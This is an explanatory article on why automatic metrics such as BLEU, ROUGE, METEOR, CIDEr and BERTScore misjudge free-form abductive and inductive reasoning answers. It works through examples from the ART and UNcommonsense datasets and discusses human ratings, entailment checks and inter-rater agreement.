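# Scoring free-form reasoning in natural language: why automatic metrics mislead and what can replace them

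## Why a reasoning answer can be right in many ways, and how answers are scored

In free-form reasoning tasks in natural language processing, a system receives some facts and writes a conclusion in its own words, which a researcher must then judge. On a multiple-choice test, the researcher only has to compare letters. For written answers, researchers have long relied on automatic metrics, which are formulas that compare the system's sentence with a reference answer, usually written beforehand by a person (many papers call it the "gold" answer). The best-known formulas come from machine translation, summarization and image captioning, where the source text or picture largely determines what a good output should convey, whereas the facts in a reasoning task often leave much more open.

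### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction is reasoning whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models form hypotheses, gives the example that if all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white.

Induction is reasoning from particular facts to a more general rule that the facts support but do not prove. Someone who has seen 99 white swans, and no others, may conclude that all swans are white, but the hundredth swan may be black.

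Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. For example, someone comes home to a wet floor and supposes that a pipe has leaked. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave this step its logical form: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A is true (reproduced in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026).

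Terms for types of reasoning vary in meaning, especially "induction". He and Chen follow Peirce and use it only for testing a hypothesis against new evidence, as when someone sees a black swan and loses confidence in the rule that all swans are white. *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses it for forming the rule, where the conclusion goes beyond its premises and applies to more cases than they mention. Asking a system to write a rule tests induction in this second sense.

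For scoring, the important distinction is between deduction and the other two types of reasoning, induction and abduction. Salimi and colleagues point out that new evidence can overturn an induction or an abduction but not a valid deduction, and that only induction and abduction add information that the premises did not contain. A grader can in principle prove a deductive conclusion from its premises, but cannot do the same for the conclusion about the leaking pipe.

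### Why one reference is not enough

One problem with comparing an answer to a reference is that people can express the same conclusion in different words. For example, "A pipe leaked" and "Water escaped from the plumbing" give the same explanation. This problem affects every kind of reasoning, including deduction.

The other problem, which philosophers call underdetermination, is that the same evidence can support different conclusions. The floor may be wet because a pipe leaked or because somebody spilled a glass of water, and without further evidence nobody can tell which. He and Chen define abduction as finding a hypothesis $h$ that entails every observation $o_i$ ($h \models o_i$ for each $i$), meaning that the observations must follow if $h$ holds. The definition doesn't require $h$ to be unique. The same is true of induction, since, as Yang and colleagues remark, several very different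 rules can all be true of the same facts.

Formal tasks can also have more than one right answer. Salimi and colleagues asked systems to supply the fact missing from a small set of logical rules, using the ProofWriter dataset. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 21.5% accuracy, but 61.6 out of 100 on an F1 measure that gives partial credit. Salimi and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty lies in the scoring, because more than one missing fact can be plausible.

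### Five metrics that compare an answer with a reference

BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and BERTScore are surface-matching metrics, which automatically score how closely the output being tested (the candidate) resembles a reference in its words or word embeddings.

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a metric for machine translation, in 2002. For each length n from one to four words, BLEU computes the precision $p_n$, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams (sequences of n adjacent words) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once. A brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of very short candidates.

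$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU multiplies its n-gram precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters for whole test sets, which IBM designed BLEU to score, but it matters a great deal for single sentences. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warned in *METEOR* that sentence-level BLEU scores can be meaningless.

METEOR is also a translation metric. It pairs up single words, matching identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms from a lexicon. From these pairs it computes precision $P$ and recall $R$, where $R$ is the share of the reference's words that have a partner in the candidate, and it weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. It then lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. This penalty depends on the number of chunks, which are unbroken runs of matching words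 in the same order.

$$\mathrm{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as recall over n-grams:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that the candidate also contains}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, although they describe very different events. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

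Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to know how well an image caption agrees with the way most people would describe the picture. CIDEr reduces all words to their stems and turns each sentence into a list of weights $g^n$, one for each n-gram. An n-gram that turns up in the descriptions of many different pictures gets a low weight, and a rare one gets a high weight. The score is the cosine similarity between the candidate's weights and those of a reference (1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they share nothing), averaged over all $m$ references $s_1$ to $s_m$:

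$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the mean of this value for n from one to four.

BERTScore replaces the matching of words with the matching of embeddings, lists of numbers with which a neural network represents words so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. The network is BERT or a relative of it, and it gives the same word different numbers in different sentences. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pair each token (a word or piece of a word) with the most similar token in the other sentence. With $x_i$ for the reference's tokens and $\hat{x}_j$ for the candidate's, all scaled to length one:

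$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions. To show why it is needed, they give the reference sentence "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

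### A worked example: wet grass

Suppose three systems are asked to explain why the grass is wet in the morning, and the reference explanation is "It rained overnight". The first answers "It never rained overnight", which shares three of its four words with the reference but means the opposite. The second answers "There was heavy rain in the night", which means the same as the reference but shares no exact word with it. The third answers "The sprinkler was left on", which also shares no word with the reference but is another valid explanation.

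The table shows scores calculated from the formulas. BLEU here uses sequences of at most two words because the reference has only three words, and CIDEr uses only single words, weighted equally.

| Answer | Acceptable? | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never rained overnight | No | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| There was heavy rain in the night | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
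| The sprinkler was left on | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four metrics give the one unacceptable answer the highest score. If ROUGE-L counts only recall, as in Lin's evaluations of summaries, "It never rained overnight" gets a perfect 1 because it contains every word of the reference in the same order.

Reversing cause and effect creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU only mildly penalizes "B because A" in place of "A because B", but in an explanation that swap is a serious error. If the reference is "The grass is wet because it rained" and the answer is "It rained because the grass is wet", the words are identical, so precision and recall are both 1. With three chunks among seven matches, METEOR is 0.96. BLEU is about 0.51.

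Stemming partly fixes the wording problem. It reduces "rained" to "rain", so the heavy-rain answer scores above zero on METEOR and CIDEr, which use stemming, and its ROUGE-L score would rise from 0 to 0.20 if stemming were added. But "night" and "overnight" have different stems, and "there was" has no counterpart in the reference, so a full paraphrase still scores far below a contradiction.

BERTScore compares embeddings, which are similar for pairs such as "rain" and "rained" or "night" and "overnight". It can therefore give the heavy-rain answer credit for nearly everything it shares in meaning with the reference. This helps in scoring answers that vary in wording. On a set of deliberately tricky paraphrase pairs, Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than the older metrics.

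It barely penalizes the word "never". Each of the three words in the reference has a near-identical partner in "It never rained overnight", so recall stays high, and "never" is only one of the four terms averaged in the precision formula. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) similarly reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation that reversed the sentiment of the original. It attributes this weakness to opposites occurring in similar contexts and so having similar embeddings. Whole-sentence embeddings have the same problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Developers nevertheless use embedding similarity to grade whether a language model's answer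 is correct, a practice that *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes and questions.

Neither stemming nor embeddings help the sprinkler answer. Stemming merges forms of one word, and embeddings match words with related meanings. But "The sprinkler was left on" does not mean that it rained, so even a flawless measure of similarity in meaning should give it a low score. The fault lies in comparing the answer only with the reference. In Zhang and colleagues' general definition, an evaluation metric is a function of two sentences, the reference and the candidate, so it does not take the wet grass into account.

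One remedy is to collect more references. METEOR and ROUGE score a candidate against each reference separately and keep the best result, so a single reference that mentions a sprinkler would be enough to give the sprinkler answer credit. CIDEr averages over the references. If 49 people out of 50 write about rain and one writes about a sprinkler, the sprinkler answer gets a fiftieth of the credit it would get from that one person's sentence alone. Vedantam and colleagues built CIDEr to measure typicality, and they observe that the sentence people like best is often not the most typical one. They also collected 50 descriptions per picture, where earlier datasets had at most five, and found that most metrics improved with more references. Explanations are harder to cover than descriptions. Somebody may have washed a car on the lawn, or there may have been heavy dew, and no list of references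 will include every such case.

### Scoring without word matching

People can judge the answer directly. In a human validity rating, a person decides whether an output is acceptable given the evidence, regardless of the reference, so the sprinkler answer passes. In a human preference test, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Vedantam and colleagues found this easier than giving an absolute mark from one to five. Human judgment takes a lot of time, however. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for one large summarization conference would take more than 3,000 hours.

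An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The checker may be a logic prover or a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to assign those three labels. An NLI model should label "It never rained overnight" as contradicting the reference, a conflict that word matching misses. It should label the sprinkler answer neutral, so a scorer has to check that answer against the observation to credit it fairly.

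Researchers can score a hypothesis by execution if it can be written as a computer program. They run the program and check whether it reproduces the observations, so they don't need a reference answer. A framework called GEAR uses this method to count how many different hypotheses fit the same facts.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another system's output, with or without a reference. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) uses one partly because it may handle negation better than BERTScore. Researchers often choose the scoring method by the type of answer. For example, *AbductionBench* (2026) uses LLM judges for explanations of unlikely everyday events and exact matching for some logic tasks.

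Metrics that reject valid answers can change which system looks best. Salimi and colleagues had eleven language models explain unlikely outcomes in everyday stories. The models' BERTScores all fell between 87.9 and 89.9 out of 100, but their win rates in pairwise comparisons with crowd workers' explanations ranged from 16.5% to 84.0%. GPT-5.4 had the highest win rate and Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, had the lowest, yet GPT-5.4 had the lower BERTScore of the two (88.4 against 89.0). Since Salimi and colleagues relied on LLM judges for much of their open-ended scoring, this is a disagreement between two automatic methods, and human ratings are needed to settle which is more accurate.

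### How researchers test a metric

The usual test of a metric is how well its scores correlate with human ratings. People and the metric score the same outputs, and the researcher computes a correlation coefficient, most often Pearson's. This coefficient is 1 if plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling one, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

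The result depends heavily on what the researcher averages first. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of how well models fill gaps in stories, sets out the two standard choices. Let $X_i$ and $Y_i$ be the human and automatic scores of all the systems on item $i$, let $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ be the systems' averages over all $n$ items, and let $C$ be the correlation:

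$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

A system-level correlation describes how well a metric ranks whole systems, while a sample-level correlation describes how far one can trust its score on a single answer. Banerjee and Lavie reported both for METEOR on translations from Chinese. Across the seven systems, METEOR's average scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, against 0.817 for BLEU. When they correlated the scores of individual sentences within each system and averaged the results over the systems, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331.

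The gap arises because averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels random errors. It does not cancel errors that always go the same way, so a system that often gives unusual but valid explanations would lose points on item after item, and its average would be too low however large the test set. System-level correlations are also calculated from few data points. Zhang and colleagues' F score correlated with human judgments at 0.988 or better on translations into English from six languages, but at 0.499 on translations from Turkish, where there were only five systems to compare.

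The human judgments used to test ROUGE and CIDEr took similarity to a human-written text as the standard. For ROUGE, Lin used judges' ratings of how much of a human-written summary a system's summary covered. For CIDEr, workers chose which of two candidate captions was more similar to a human caption, and the metric's accuracy was the share of pairs on which it agreed with the majority. Good results on these tests do not show that either metric can recognize a valid answer that differs from the reference. The evidence is mixed even in the fields these metrics were designed for. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of studies comparing automatic metrics with human ratings, calls the evidence inconclusive overall. It cites one study that found automatic metrics better at judging adequacy than fluency, and another that found most of them closer to human ratings of fluency than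 of accuracy.

Human ratings are only useful as a standard if the raters agree with one another. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who both call most answers valid will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 explanations valid and agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree by chance on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 indicate substantial agreement.

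Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. If two raters each reject five of 100 answers, but never the same ones, they agree on 90% of the answers and kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers also use kappa to compare an LLM judge with a person, and the natural baseline is then the kappa between two people. If two people reach only 0.4 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.4 with either of them agrees about as well as a second person would.

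## Explaining what happened between two events in a story: ART and UNcommonsense

Short stories are a good source of abduction problems, because someone who knows how a story begins and ends can usually think of something that might have happened in between. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used such stories to build ART (Abductive Reasoning in narrative Text), the first large dataset for testing abduction in everyday language. Each item has an earlier and a later observation. In one example, Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window open a crack. When she comes home, the house is a mess. One possible explanation is that a thief got in through the window.

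ART supports two tasks. In αNLI (abductive natural language inference), a system sees the two observations and two possible explanations, and picks the more plausible one. In αNLG (abductive natural language generation), it sees only the observations and writes an explanation itself. In a later dataset, UNcommonsense, the task is to explain unlikely outcomes, and people judged the explanations by comparing them in pairs. The models in these experiments date from 2017 to 2023, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The experiments are still useful for comparing scoring methods, because people and metrics scored the same systems.

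### Building ART

The observations come from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories with clear beginnings and endings. For each story, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read the beginning and the ending and answered the question "What happened in-between?" They had to use fewer than ten words, write as if for a child and add nothing extraneous. Other workers then made these explanations implausible by adding or removing at most four words. Because the implausible versions differ so little from the plausible ones, a system cannot easily tell them apart by style.

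The full ART dataset has about 20,000 pairs of observations and more than 200,000 explanations. The training set averages about four different plausible explanations per story, so workers given the same story seldom wrote the same sentence.

For the development and test questions, Bhagavatula and colleagues kept one plausible and one implausible explanation per story. They chose these pairs by adversarial filtering, which looks for pairs that are hard for a particular model. They trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. Where BERT chose correctly, they often replaced the pair with a harder one from the same story's pool. They repeated these steps for 50 rounds, and BERT's accuracy fell from over 88% to 68.9%.

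### Choosing between two explanations

Any situation has a huge number of possible explanations. Bhagavatula and colleagues made αNLI a choice between two explanations because that makes automatic scoring easy and reliable. The score is the share of questions on which the system picks the official answer. The majority choice of crowd workers was correct on 91.4% of the test questions. The larger language models in *AbductionBench* now choose correctly about 88–94% of the time.

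The multiple-choice format removes the problem of varied wording, but a question can still have several valid answers. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked workers where the story stopped making sense when it included the implausible explanation, using 1,000 test questions. In 32.5% of cases the explanation was unlikely after the first observation, and in 45.3% it was unlikely to lead to the second. In the other 22.2% the story made sense, so the "wrong" answer was an acceptable explanation, though less plausible than the official one.

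Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 human answers to each of the 1,532 development questions. The majority disagreed with the official answer on 10.64% of them. In one of these questions, Sadie is on a huge hike, then pushes herself and reaches the peak. The official explanation is that she wanted to go to the top, but 58 of the 100 people preferred the explanation that she almost gave up midway. In another, Uncle Jock becomes rich and is poor again after a year. The official explanation is that he spent his money on extravagant things, but 52 people chose the explanation that he managed his finances badly. Most people would probably accept either explanation.

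Careless answers probably don't explain these splits. Nie and colleagues removed workers who did badly on questions with near-unanimous answers. They also gave 200 of the questions to 100 new people. The new group's majority agreed with the first group's on 97% of the questions but with the official answer on only 88.5%.

Nie and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much people agreed. BERT and similar models answered about 90% of questions correctly where agreement was highest, but most of them answered less than 60% correctly where it was lowest. A system that has learned to choose good explanations can therefore lose points on questions where people are almost evenly divided.

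### Why "follows from" differs from "would explain"

Bhagavatula and colleagues found that an entailment model was poor at choosing between explanations, although checking entailment seems a natural way to grade them because it compares meaning instead of words. They tested ESIM+ELMo, one of the better NLI models of the time, which combines an NLI network from 2017 with word embeddings from 2018. It had scored 88.9% on ordinary NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After they retrained it on ART, it chose the right explanation only 58.8% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. This was no better than the 59.5% reached by a version of BERT that was given the two explanations but neither observation.

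The 30-point drop exaggerates the difference between the two tasks. Ordinary NLI has three labels and αNLI has two options, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Adversarial filtering also made ART harder for models other than BERT. But the fact that the original model was trained for a different task doesn't fully explain the drop, because an architecture that did well on entailment still learned little about explanation when it was retrained on examples of good and bad explanations.

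Entailment and explanation differ in direction, so a good explanation may not follow from the observations it explains. "A thief broke in" explains Jenny's two observations, but an NLI model given them as premises should label it neutral, because the house could be a mess for other reasons. "Jenny's house was untidy when she got home" is entailed but explains nothing. A grader that accepted only entailed answers would reject the first answer and accept the second.

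Reversing the check helps only in part. The formal definition of abduction in the previous section requires the hypothesis to entail the observations. But "a thief broke in" doesn't entail that Jenny found a mess, since a careful thief might leave none. It only makes the mess likely, and only to a reader who knows how burglars usually behave. A grader that required strict entailment in this direction would reject most good everyday explanations. It would also accept any answer that repeated the second observation, because every sentence entails itself.

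Bhagavatula and colleagues describe the task in terms of probability instead. With $O_1$ and $O_2$ for the observations, the best explanation $h$ is the one with the highest probability given both, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(h \mid O_1, O_2) \propto P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)\; P(h \mid O_1).$$

The first factor is how likely the ending becomes if the explanation is true, and the second is how likely the explanation was in the first place. "Aliens ransacked the house" does well on the first, since it would account for the mess, but very badly on the second.

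Both factors depend on the beginning of the story. In another example, Carl goes to a store desperately looking for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. One explanation is that the cashier was rude, and the other is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. A model that compares each explanation with one observation at a time will tend to pick the rude cashier, because rude cashiers annoy shoppers in general. To see that the tortilla explanation is better, a model has to consider Carl's goal and his frustration together.

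In *Generating Hypothetical Events for Abductive Inference*, Paul and Frank (2021) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to write the next event in a story if a given explanation were true. Their system then picked the explanation whose predicted event was closest to the real second observation, as measured by BERTScore. In one story, Dotty is grumpy and later feels much better. Given the explanation that she ate something bad, the model predicted that she started to feel sick. Given the explanation that she called some close friends, it predicted that they tried to make her happy. The system chose correctly 60.08% of the time, slightly better than the retrained NLI model. When Paul and Frank instead trained BERT jointly to compare the predicted events and choose the explanation, accuracy rose to 72.2%. Comparing the prediction with the outcome is closer to what "would explain" means,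 but BERTScore did not make that comparison well.

### Scoring written explanations

αNLG systems write their own explanations instead of choosing from a list, so Bhagavatula and colleagues scored them in two ways. They computed BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and BERTScore with workers' explanations as the references. They also collected human validity ratings by showing crowd workers the two observations with a single explanation and asking whether it explained them.

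Bhagavatula and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2. The first had no training on ART and continued the text after the two observations and the word "Because". The second learned from ART's explanations. The other two also received commonsense knowledge from COMeT, a model that generates inferences about an event, such as what a person intends or how others will react. One received these inferences as text and the other as embeddings. For comparison, they scored a held-out human-written explanation in the same way.

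| Source of the explanation | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE | CIDEr | BERTScore | Valid according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training on ART | 0.0 | 9.29 | 9.99 | 3.34 | 36.69 | – |
| GPT-2 trained on ART | 2.23 | 16.71 | 22.83 | 33.54 | 48.74 | 42.26 |
| Same, with COMeT text | 2.29 | 16.73 | 22.51 | 31.99 | 48.46 | 38.28 |
| Same, with COMeT embeddings | 3.03 | 17.66 | 22.93 | 32.00 | 48.52 | 44.56 |
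| Human worker | 8.25 | 26.71 | 30.40 | 53.56 | 53.30 | 96.03 |

People accepted 96.03% of the human-written explanations, yet these got a BLEU of only 8.25 out of 100 and a BERTScore of 53.30. The references were also written by people, so the scores are low largely because two people seldom explain a story in similar words. This lowers BLEU most because it depends on matching four-word sequences, and the explanations average only about 8.5 words.

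All five metrics correctly rank the human explanations first, but BERTScore greatly understates their lead. The best model's explanations had a BERTScore of 48.52, less than five points below the human ones, although people accepted fewer than half of the model's explanations. The BERTScore gap between untrained GPT-2 and the best model is two and a half times as large as the gap between the best model and the human explanations. Someone who saw only the BERTScore results might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

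Most of the metrics also rank the three trained models incorrectly. People accepted the model with COMeT embeddings most often (44.56%), then the one without added knowledge (42.26%), then the one with COMeT text (38.28%). CIDEr and BERTScore both rank the model without added knowledge first. On METEOR, that model scores 16.71 and the one with COMeT text 16.73, practically a tie, although their human acceptance rates differ by four points. BLEU also ranks those two in the wrong order. Only ROUGE matches the human order, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.32 points.

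Some of these errors are more certain than others. If workers rated all 3,059 test items, the standard error of the difference between two models' validity ratings is about 1.3 percentage points. The 2.3-point difference between the top two models could then be chance, so the errors in the CIDEr and BERTScore results may only involve two models of nearly equal quality. The four-point difference that METEOR does not reflect is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. CIDEr has a similar error for the two COMeT models, with scores of 31.99 and 32.00 although people's ratings are more than six points apart.

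A later rerun suggests that ROUGE's correct ranking was partly luck. Kim (2022), in *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?*, generated new explanations with the same three kinds of model. Each model scored highest on at least one of five metrics. BLEU and METEOR were highest for the model with COMeT embeddings, ROUGE for the one with COMeT text (by 0.01), and CIDEr and BERTScore for the one without added knowledge. This time the model with embeddings had the lowest ROUGE score. Kim collected no human ratings, so the correct order of the new outputs is unknown.

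Kim also printed a selection of failures next to the reference explanations, and at least one looks like a good answer. In that story, a narrator who loves video games could not play until buying "a new one". The reference is "Sadly my playstation broke after a flood", and the model with COMeT embeddings wrote "I had a cracked computer." A broken computer would explain the wait as well as a broken console, but the two sentences share only the word "a", so the ROUGE-L formula gives 0.17. In another story, a cat suns itself where light comes through a window and then sleeps there for two hours. The reference has the cat making itself comfortable in the sunlight, while a model without added knowledge wrote "The cat was sleeping in a shady spot". The shady spot contradicts the first observation, but the sentence has a ROUGE-L of 0.35 because it shares "the cat" and "in" with the reference.

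The metrics do better when systems differ widely in quality. *GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) set up public leaderboards on which crowd workers rate every submitted system, and αNLG was one of the tasks. Workers chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which GENIE converts to a score from 0 to 100. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 75.9, and a GPT-2 system with no training on the task scored 45.1. T5-11B also scored higher on ROUGE (44.6 against 19.7), on SacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU (19.5 against 1.8), and on BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings (−22.2 against −84.5). A difference this large is easy to detect, but researchers usually want to know whether a small change to a model has improved it, and on ART the metrics could not show this reliably.

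### Explaining unlikely outcomes

Most endings in ART are fairly ordinary. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) collected outcomes that seem not to fit an everyday story and asked for explanations that would make them likely. Salimi and colleagues used this dataset to compare eleven language models. In one example, Scott cooks tacos and shares them with a friend, who is so offended that he asks Scott to leave. A crowd worker explained that the friend was a strict vegetarian and that Scott told him only after the meal that the tacos contained beef.

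The unlikely outcomes in UNcommonsense come from the wrong answers in two older multiple-choice datasets. The un-RocStories part pairs each four-sentence story with the wrong one of its two possible endings. The un-SocialIQA part uses questions about social situations. For un-SocialIQA, Zhao and colleagues kept the wrong answer that GPT-3 gave the lowest probability and had GPT-4 write more improbable answers. They also had GPT-4 rate how likely each outcome was from 1 to 5, and dropped those rated 4 or 5. This left 20,947 pairs of a context and an outcome.

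Zhao and colleagues collected explanations for each pair from several sources. Of 520 crowd workers who took a qualifying test, 204 passed. They asked workers for explanations that were relevant to both the context and the outcome, contradicted neither, were plausible in themselves, and were persuasive enough to make the outcome believable. To get a variety of explanations, they gave each development and test pair to at least three workers. They also gave GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) three examples and had it write its own explanations. GPT-4 then edited the workers' explanations to make them more specific and, as a control, edited some of its own.

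Workers who had written good explanations then compared explanations two at a time, judging one better, both equally good or both equally bad. Zhao and colleagues used 500 context-outcome pairs from each part of the dataset, and every comparison was against GPT-4's unedited explanation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each source won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Compared with GPT-4's own explanation | un-SocialIQA: won | un-SocialIQA: lost | un-RocStories: won | un-RocStories: lost |
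|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 30.8 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 42.6 |
| Crowd worker, edited by GPT-4 | 43.2 | 20.0 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4, edited by GPT-4 | 33.8 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 28.2 |

(In the original table, the figures for crowd workers on un-RocStories add up to 110.8%. They would add up to 100% if the share of "equally bad" pairs were 1.2 instead of the printed 12.0.)

On the social questions, the crowd workers' explanations did about as well as GPT-4's. On the stories, GPT-4's explanations won more than twice as often as the workers'. After GPT-4 edited the workers' explanations, they beat GPT-4's own on both parts. Editing helped GPT-4's explanations less, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best results came from combining a human idea with a model's attention to detail.

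One example from UNcommonsense shows what the editing added. A band begins to perform, the electricity goes off and nobody can see, but the outcome is that people danced in a well-lit room. The crowd worker wrote "Suddenly, they found the light switch." GPT-4 suggested that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically. In the edited version, the band's manager finds the circuit breaker and restores the power. Zhao and colleagues say the worker's idea is likely but leaves a large gap, while GPT-4's is detailed but less likely to happen.

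The conclusion about combining people and models needs qualifying because the edited explanations were much longer, averaging 78 tokens. The workers' originals averaged about 22, and GPT-4's own explanations averaged 38 on the stories and 26 on the social questions. Raters may have liked the extra detail as much as the human idea. Length cannot fully explain the preference, though, because GPT-4's edits to its own explanations barely changed their length and still won more often than they lost on the social questions.

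Second, the workers had received more detailed instructions than GPT-4. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions, the edited human explanations still won on the social questions, 44% to 21%, but nearly tied on the stories, 35% to 34%. Their evidence that people's explanations are more varied is also weak. The average distance between the embeddings of two explanations was 1.29 for workers and 1.26 for GPT-4, and the workers' explanations generally had less varied word sequences than GPT-4's.

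The raters agreed only moderately. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.43 and 0.55. That is reasonable with four possible answers, including two kinds of tie, but it makes a difference of a few points in win rate weak evidence of a difference in quality.

### Human preference and human validity

Zhao and colleagues also collected validity ratings, so the two kinds of human judgment can be compared directly. People answered seven yes/no questions about each explanation. One of the systems was GPT-2 XL, a large version of GPT-2, which Zhao and colleagues trained by having it begin explanations that GPT-4 then finished. The table shows the percentage of favorable answers on 100 un-RocStories examples.

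| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL trained with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant to the context? | 98 | 100 |
| Is it relevant to the outcome? | 95 | 94 |
| Is it free of self-contradiction? | 99 | 94 |
| Is it consistent with the context? | 94 | 97 |
| Is it consistent with the outcome? | 91 | 94 |
| Could it happen in this context? | 90 | 88 |
| Does it make the outcome more likely? | 85 | 86 |

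Both systems average about 93%, and no difference is larger than five points, which is well within chance for 100 examples. Yet when raters compared their explanations side by side, GPT-2 XL won 17% of the comparisons and lost 67%.

Both results can be correct, because the seven questions test whether an explanation is acceptable, while the comparison tests which of two explanations is better. "Suddenly, they found the light switch" is relevant, possible and consistent with the outcome, so it could pass most or all of the questions. A rater can still prefer the story about the circuit breaker because it deals with the power failure. When both explanations are acceptable, raters can still compare how specific, likely and complete they are. This is useful when nearly every output is acceptable. On αNLG, GPT-4 got at least 97% favorable answers to each of the seven questions, which leaves almost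 no room for a better system to score higher.

A preference between two explanations doesn't show whether either is good. The better of two bad explanations still wins, and an acceptable explanation can lose to an excellent one. Zhao and colleagues' "equally good" and "equally bad" options recover some of this information for ties but not for wins, and one of their results tables merges the two options into a single "tie" column. A researcher who wants to know how often a system gives an acceptable explanation has to measure that separately.

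Win rates also depend on the opponent. In Salimi and colleagues' 2026 tests, which used a language model as the judge, GPT-5.4 won 84.0% of comparisons with crowd workers' original explanations but 61.5% of comparisons with GPT-4's edited versions. Khashabi and colleagues chose ratings on a fixed scale for GENIE partly so that they could compare each new system with all the earlier ones. A preference test would need a new round of comparisons for that, or at least the same opponent every time.

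The wording of a validity question also matters. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked workers whether an explanation explained the observations, and the workers accepted 42.26% of the output of GPT-2 trained on ART. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the explanation made the outcome more likely, and people said yes for 85% of the explanations that GPT-2 XL wrote for the same dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from GPT-2 XL being larger and having been trained on explanations by GPT-4. But the second question is also easier to satisfy, since a detail can make an outcome slightly more likely without explaining it.

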